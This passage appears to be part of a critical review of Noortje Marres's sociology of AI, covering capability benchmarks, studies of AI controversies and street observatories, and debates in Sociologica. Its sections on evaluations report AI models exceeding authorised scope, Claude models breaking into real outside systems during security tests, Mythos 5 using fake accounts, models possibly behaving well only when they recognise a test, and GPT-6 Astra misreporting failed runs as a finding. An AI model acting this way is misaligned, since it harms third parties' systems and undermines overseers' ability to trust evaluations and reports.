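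A follower of Marres might point out that this achievement also had a setting. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that one researcher directed dozens of AI agents over 11 days to produce an earlier computer-checked proof of the same theorem. Mathematicians had proved the theorem long before that. But a checker, while it helps by rejecting mistakes, does not supply the missing steps. Nothing made Fermat's theorem easier to prove in the way that the fence in Coventry made the car's task easier.

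The same abilities also appear in very different tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A setup specific to one demonstration could not easily explain both results.

Tests of a model can reveal dispositions as well as abilities. OpenAI built an evaluation, informed by an incident involving the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its released version, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The difference probably lies mainly in the models, since both faced the same evaluation. The test also counts against Marres's description of the field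 in 2022, because OpenAI took a harmful event seriously as evidence about its technology by turning it into a scenario.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) notes that policymakers, activists, researchers and users, as well as developers, want to know exactly what models can do. It adds that the British government has called for a "toolbox" of techniques to measure and communicate these capabilities.

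### Benchmark scores and office work

Two cases from 2026 help show where the model-centred account is enough and where it is not. Neither comes from Marres, and she might apply her argument to them differently.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders scored each result against the criteria they would use for an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

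In November, Epoch ran the test with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the index. Anyone choosing between them for work at Epoch would have missed this difference by looking only at the index.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why the two kinds of test can give different results. Benchmarks often contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. At Epoch, models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code for a pilot experiment and ran it, but set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then misjudged what had happened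 and presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

This supports Marres's view that success on well-specified tasks can hide problems elsewhere, and it is a reason to test models more realistically. It does not show that capability belongs to the setting, because Epoch gave the models the same tasks and judged them by the same standard, and they still scored differently. Her idea of distributed capacities applies more directly to the editing that follows. Hong and colleagues write that a human still has to evaluate such work and fix each mistake, so any finished article would be the joint product of the model and an editor. But Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

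The choice of workplace also affects the ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in fields including chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but judged it bad at software engineering. Gerlitz's question about where to draw the boundary therefore applies to tests of real work too. A law firm would learn more from testing models on its own documents than from either ranking.

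### Break-ins during safety tests

In the other case, the setting and the model's dispositions both contributed to the harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the real internet. They ran without the usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

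The models had to get right what sociologists call the definition of the situation. Anthropic judged that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. In an earlier statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

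A correct network configuration would have kept the same models away from real systems. A more cautious model might also have stopped once it noticed signs that the supposed simulation was real. An investigator would need to consider both the model and its setting to find both remedies. Anthropic's account includes both, so a developer can reach this conclusion without drawing on sociology.

Anthropic's investigation also partly answers Burkhardt. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. This gives some context for the four anecdotes, but most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity for a break-in, so dividing four by 481 million would not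 give a meaningful rate. The transcripts record what the model did, and may not show how the people whose systems it entered discovered or dealt with the intrusion.

A separate incident gives more weight to disposition. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so a faulty connection does not explain the series of unauthorised actions the model took. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognised that they were in a test, in which case their good behaviour might not carry over to ordinary use. To find out, testers would have to keep the model and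 the task the same and vary the signs that the model is being watched.

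## Studies of AI in public debate, city streets and social science, 2021 to 2026

When Marres faced the question about anecdotes in 2022, she was already working on Shaping AI, a three-year project that collected problems with AI more systematically. It studied public debate about AI in Britain, France, Germany and Canada between 2012 and 2022.

### AI frictions

The British team began in autumn 2021 by writing to 250 experts to ask what had been most controversial about AI in the previous ten years, rather than by searching newspapers or Twitter for arguments about it. They received 53 replies. They counted anyone with a stake in the issue and a commitment to genuine debate as an expert, so activists and artists qualified as well as academics. Marres described the results in a lecture to Britain's National Centre for Research Methods, which published the transcript (NCRM 2024).

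Sociologists of science usually define a controversy as a public disagreement between experts, but the replies contained few of these. The team sorted the material in the replies into *topics*, *frictions* and *problematisations*. A topic is a general area of concern, such as discrimination by algorithms in the courts. An *AI friction* is a system, site or incident in which AI causes demonstrable trouble, harm or dispute in a particular setting. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that it was racially biased. A problematisation, in the general usage of science studies, is an account of what the problem is, for instance that judges should not rely on a score they cannot examine.

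Frictions were especially prominent in the replies. Facial recognition and corporate research culture each had an unusually wide range of them. Respondents mentioned Timnit Gebru, who had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, and her departure from Google. They also mentioned GPT-3, a year before ChatGPT appeared.

The teams in France, Canada and Germany held their consultations in 2022 and 2023, and the frictions they found were mainly about large language models. Marres told her audience that the object of the research had proved unstable, because different communities found different things controversial. Timing offers a simpler explanation, since the British experts answered first and might well have said the same as the others if the team had asked them in 2023.

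In *A tale of two controversies* (2026), Poletti, Marres and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a change over time. They examined which topics respondents connected with which frictions. Frictions over applications such as image recognition had sustained links to specific topics, while generative AI had thin links to many topics. They call this a shift from "deep" to "wide" controversies. They argue that deep controversies are better suited to democratic governance because they tend to involve organised groups with a demonstrable stake. A wide controversy spreads concern among the general public, and it is harder to say who owes whom an answer.

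Gebru's departure is a reason not to tie this too closely to the technology, because the dispute was about how one company treated its researchers as well as about large language models. The links may have been thin in 2022 and 2023 partly because people had not yet found out where chatbots would cause trouble. The 53 replies came from people who chose to answer, so they can show what engaged experts had in mind, but not which problems were most common or most serious.

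### Reading Twitter by hand and by machine

The British team next collected Twitter debates about some of the frictions. They coded conversations by hand, using a codebook, and also ran the tweets through BERTopic, a program that finds topics without a preset list. BERTopic uses a pre-trained language model to turn each text into a long series of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups texts with similar numbers and describes each group by its distinctive words.

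The hand coding was frustrating. One conversation began with a defence of Google over Gebru's departure and became an argument about whether bias in language models comes only from their data. The coders had to assign it one or more topics, and felt that they were no longer analysing the lively exchange they had wanted to study.

BERTopic's codes for the environmental impact of language models nearly matched those of the human coders. But where the coders had written "corporate research culture", BERTopic produced words such as "resigned" and "didn't resign", and where they had written about white male privilege in AI, it produced "antiracism" and "racism". The program would usually be evaluated by how often its codes agreed with the coders', but Marres found the differences more interesting. The coders had named structural problems, while the program's words were closer to what people were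 disputing. She concluded that researchers could use such differences to explore how people negotiate meaning, without asking which set of codes was right.

She gives the program slightly too much credit when she suggests that it captured how unresolved the debate was. A list containing "resigned" and "didn't resign" shows only that both expressions were distinctive of a group of tweets. Readers can recognize the dispute if they already know the story. The comparison also covered the whole dataset, so it can't show which method gave a better reading of any particular conversation, though it did give the researchers a reason to go back to the tweets.

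### "The controversy is not the situation"

In October 2025 *Big Data & Society* published a special issue on AI controversies, which Marres edited with Anna Jobin, Christian Katzenbach and Anders Kristian Munk. Their introduction is titled "On the controversiality of AI: The controversy is not the situation". Researchers have often welcomed public controversies about science as democratic because they let outsiders question experts. According to Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025), an announcement from Jobin's institute, the editors argue that controversies about AI can also limit participation. They want researchers to connect these disputes to the social frictions and political tensions that they "produce, conceal, mirror or amplify".

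The subtitle distinguishes public arguments about AI from what people have to deal with where AI is used. Thousands of people could follow the argument over whether Google had fired Gebru. But someone whose benefit claim goes wrong because a language model summarised it badly may never appear in such an argument, or even know that a model was involved.

Lucy Suchman's study of photocopier users shaped this line of research. In her article for the special issue, *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), she warns that critics who argue about AI without questioning whether it is a single thing may help to sustain that idea. She calls for closer attention to where particular techniques are used and to their politics and effects. In *The Shape-Shifter*, Gobbo, Marres and colleagues (2026) cite a media analysis from the same issue, which found that industry narratives and interests strongly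 influence reporting on AI.

A controversy over AI can still change a situation that the debate leaves out. In one of the British cases, the Royal Free Hospital in London gave the AI company DeepMind a large amount of patient data. Experts raised the issue, and the public then became involved through press reports and court cases.

### The Shape-shifter workshop

Gobbo and colleagues wanted to know how to get "from the AI controversies we currently have to the AI controversies we need". In March 2023 they invited people who had responded to the consultation to a workshop in London. The 35 participants included people from Amnesty, the government's Office for AI, AstraZeneca and the Serpentine Galleries. They sat at five tables, each with a dossier on one controversy, and judged that controversy on five scales: how relevant it was, how far the public took part, whether it was local or global,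 how many actors held power and how hard it would be to solve.

For each scale, participants cut a strip of cardboard to a length that showed their position, wrote their reasons on it and stacked it on a nail. Each table then agreed on a single length for each scale and cut it from thicker card. Finally, they used plasticine to model the controversy as they thought it should be.

All five groups judged that a few actors held most of the power. Many, but not all, thought experts dominated the dispute, and most placed it at both the local and the global level. One group bent its cardboard into a horseshoe to avoid choosing. The COMPAS group chopped up a strip to represent exclusion, and compared its finished stack to the statues that Black Lives Matter protesters had pulled down.

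The agreement about power is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants had all answered the same consultation and many worked on the harms of technology. Gobbo and colleagues treat departures from the instructions as a form of criticism, aimed at AI, the controversy or the method itself. This is a generous way to listen to people, but it makes it hard to say how the method could fail, since following the instructions and cutting them to pieces both count as successes.

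### AI in the Street

The workshop brought in people who already had opinions about AI, whereas a project Marres joined in 2024 sought out people who happened to live or work near AI systems. *Reciprocity Deficits* (Taylor, Marres and colleagues, 2025) describes five "everyday AI observatories", four in Britain and one in Australia.

| Place | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, city centre | Local government staff in planning and technology | Took a walk about accessibility and discussed it |
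| Coventry, Holyhead Road | Residents and an arts company | Took a "sensing walk" and drew diagrams |
| Edinburgh, Leith Walk | Residents, other users of the street, public and creative organisations | Took data walks; passers-by answered prompts from a large black box |
| Logan, Queensland | Residents, small business owners and workers, a film-maker | Told stories and gave interviews about drone deliveries |
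| South and east London | Residents and artists | Mapped AI at three workshops |

Holyhead Road is part of a test site for automated vehicles, with boxes of roadside equipment on its lampposts and traffic lights. The participants could see the boxes but had little to say about them. One said the cameras "do not communicate with us, they are above our heads, literally". The street did have signs about speed cameras and number-plate recognition, and a poster about the planning application for the test site. Another participant found these messages one-sided, "not a negotiation, but a way of giving orders".

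In Cambridge, the walkers found a notice about AI-enabled cameras posted at standing eye level, where a wheelchair user could not read it. In Logan, the drones' loading stations stood behind walls and barbed wire. At first, many residents there had enjoyed ordering coffee by drone, and local shops had sold through the service. When the trial ended, the operator, Wing, a sister company of Google, turned to large chains. One man who had used the service said they "pulled out virtually overnight".

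Taylor and colleagues describe a *reciprocity deficit*, a disruption of the responsive relations that organise encounters in city streets. They take the idea from the urbanist Jane Jacobs, who thought that streets stay safe and trustworthy because people there watch out for each other. A shopkeeper who sees a child fall can go and help, and the child's mother can thank her or tell her not to interfere. The equipment on the lamppost also monitors the street, but people there cannot get a response from it. This problem differs from the usual complaint that AI is a black box, because people might still feel that the sensor had nothing to do with them even if an engineer explained exactly how it works.

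It is less clear that the deficit comes from AI. Participants talked about loyalty cards, Google Street View and a camera that one of them thought only alerted an advertising company when its screen had failed. A woman in Edinburgh pointed out that if someone attacked her at a bus stop, nobody would be watching the camera to send help. She was complaining about ordinary CCTV, and a system that recognised the attack and called someone would reduce the deficit she described. Several participants had hopes of this kind. People in London imagined lighting and traffic signals that adapted to pedestrians with poor sight, and a charity worker in Edinburgh praised Google's translation app for helping immigrants find work.

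The study is good evidence that people can feel watched and ignored at once, and it identifies practical faults, such as the Cambridge notice, that a technical test of the cameras would not reveal. It cannot show how many people feel this way. The groups were small, and Taylor and colleagues give no total. They used different methods at each site, so a contrast between Logan and Cambridge might reflect the interviews and walks as much as the places. Testing the suggestion that AI is eroding trust in public space would require measurements over time, preferably with similar streets without such equipment for comparison. Taylor and colleagues value street projects for drawing out local awareness, and do not claim to describe whole populations.

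Rachel Coldicutt, who researches the social effects of technology and co-wrote the paper, gave the best defence of such work in her response to Marres's 2024 lecture. Regulators ask for evidence that a harm is widespread. She argued that by the time a pollster can turn an issue into a yes-or-no question, everybody already knows about it. Residents who map what is happening around them might notice an issue earlier, though someone would still have to find out which early signs lead to anything.

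### Absence and withdrawal

In *The Non-Human Standpoint*, a talk at a Berlin conference, Marres (2024) said that the project's researchers had met AI mainly as a barrier to interaction, in the form of oversized antennas and cluttered lampposts, though they also saw "hesitating machines" that had trouble with the street. In March 2025 she argued, according to the University of Cambridge's summary of her talk there, that AI lacks a "social interface" in the street and appears only through proxies such as smart traffic lights. She went further that December, arguing, in the university's summary, that contemporary AI is "first and foremost defined by its withdrawal from social arrangements", unlike the digital platforms of the 2010s, which still combined the social and the technical.

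This finding describes the lampposts on Holyhead Road well, but not AI in general. A chatbot is almost entirely a social interface, and even in Logan people could order from the drones and watch them arrive. The finding is also hard to reconcile with her account of the 2017 Coventry trial, in which the car's arrival disoriented people. Equipment can hardly confuse people who do not notice it, although it can still exclude them from decisions about their street.

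### The case against delegating knowledge to AI

In her 2024 lecture, Marres discussed social scientists' own use of AI. She began with a chatbot that could supposedly run focus groups in 100 languages, and a company that promised to save researchers 80% of their time and costs. She had little objection to using AI for what she calls operational tasks, such as transcribing an interview, which are meant to preserve meaning. She was concerned about the "delegation of knowledge acts", in which a researcher hands AI work that creates meaning, such as deciding what a speaker's remark is about. Gilardi and colleagues, for example, had claimed that ChatGPT outperformed human coders at this kind of work, even when it was given no examples to learn from.

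Some of her objections concern bias. Ashwin and colleagues found that language models were less accurate on interviews in languages other than English, and that their accuracy varied with the speaker's social and economic background. Marres expects that if cheap tools work best on mainstream English material, researchers will study more of it, and studies designed around minority communities will come to look like a luxury. Better models could weaken this argument.

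Marres's main objection would still apply if the models improved. People often define AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Evaluators then judge machine and human by the same standard, such as how often their codes agree. Marres thinks this assumes that the two are doing the same thing, and that each remark has a stable meaning for both to find. Remarks in the Gebru debate often had no stable meaning. She prefers a proposal by the computational social scientist Petter Törnberg, in which researchers use a model in a study only if they can align its work with theirs, rather than assuming alignment from the start.

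Agreement scores are less restrictive than Marres suggests. A researcher can use them to check whether a model's output is good enough for a particular purpose without believing that the model reads as a person does. Her own project needed such a check because the team used language models to decide which tweets belonged to the debates they were studying. By her definition, deciding this is a knowledge act. If the model wrongly discards a tweet, it never reaches a human reader who might find it interesting.

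### The 2026 debate in *Sociologica*

Two years later Marres edited a debate on these questions for the journal *Sociologica*. In *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?* (2026), she asked the contributors whether AI would push sociology towards the natural sciences or towards the interpretation of meaning. Auguste Comte, one of sociology's founders, used the term "social physics" for a science that would discover the laws of society.

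Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, think there can be no such laws, because people change their behaviour when they learn what researchers have found. In a physical system, they write, "the components do not read the papers written about them". Sociologists call this feedback between knowledge and action *reflexivity*. Older computer simulations left it out because their agents followed a few fixed rules, such as moving house in a simulated city whenever too few neighbours belonged to their own group. An agent built on a language model can argue about whether the neighbours matter, so researchers who use such agents may have to take meaning seriously even if sociologists haven't persuaded them to.

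Törnberg and Uitermark are wary of their own suggestion. The researcher knows why an agent moved if it follows a fixed rule, but a language model's output depends on billions of parameters. It is also very hard to show that such a simulation matches the real world. And because the models were trained on social science texts, they may recognise a famous scenario and reproduce the published result. Even at best, the agents would not explain institutions or inequality.

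Michael Castelle, who worked with Marres on Shaping AI, argues in *Is Language Social Action?* (2026) that simulations with language agents show how little attention many sociological theories of action have paid to language. He wants sociology to correct this "linguistic deficit" before anyone attempts a new social physics.

Friese (2026), in *Interpretivism and AI*, doubts that these methods amount to interpretation. She discusses computational grounded theory, whose developer, Laura Nelson, says that it can "measure meaning". Researchers in grounded theory traditionally go through an interview line by line, describing what the speaker is doing, and build their theory from those descriptions. For Friese, measuring may help with this work but has a different goal. She objects to presenting measurement as interpretation, not to measurement itself. Marres's summary, which emphasises the bodies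 and feelings that computation removes, makes Friese sound more hostile than she is. Friese accepts that interpretive researchers often need to count, and offers Marres's situational analytics as a good example of how to combine counting with interpretation.

Gane and Burrows (2026) argue in *Sociology and the Politics of AI* that the whole discussion of method overlooks why AI matters, which is that institutions build it into their routine administration, not that it is "intelligent". They examine *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that looked forward to wealthy people escaping taxation and democratic control. The investor Peter Thiel has called it the most influential book he has read. Thiel co-founded the data company Palantir, which won a National Health Service contract initially worth £330 million. Gane and Burrows say they are tracing affinities between ideas and institutions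 and have not shown that the book caused anything. They also argue that the language of "AI safety" often lends legitimacy to private control of systems with public consequences.

### Negative reflexivity

The hopeful contributors assume that people will go on responding to what they learn about their society. Marres's own view builds on Gane and Burrows's warning. She proposes the term *negative reflexivity* for the possibility that AI dismantles the conditions that make such responses possible. A council that introduces a bad bus timetable normally hears about it from passengers and changes it. If automated submissions swamp its consultations and a contractor's software sets the timetable, the complaints may no longer reach anyone who can act on them. Marres calls the general result "the hollowing out" of society, and fears that there may eventually be no society left in the 20th-century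 sense of an inclusive, fairly autonomous community supported by a welfare state.

Testing a single model could not settle this claim about risk, because every system involved might work as intended and pass its evaluations while people gradually lost the ability to govern themselves. Marres cites a 2026 working paper by Piedrahita and colleagues, who describe similar dangers from a computer science perspective, including overloaded channels for public participation and public bodies that adopt a developer's values along with its software.

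She does not measure how far this has gone. To test the claim, researchers could follow public bodies as they adopt AI and record how often complaints lead to changed decisions. They would also have to separate the effects of AI from those of budget cuts, which Taylor and colleagues link to AI in British cities. The evidence from facial recognition is mixed so far. A British court found its use by South Wales Police unlawful in 2020, after campaigners challenged it, so the means of correction still worked. Taylor and colleagues report that the use of AI in British streets has expanded since.

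Her phrase "By the time AI is finished with us" also fits poorly with her earlier work, because it suggests that AI is a single actor with a plan. Suchman warned against this picture, and Marres herself challenged it in her street research in Coventry. The contracts and procurement decisions that Gane and Burrows discuss fit her approach better, because people signed the contracts and could decide not to renew them.
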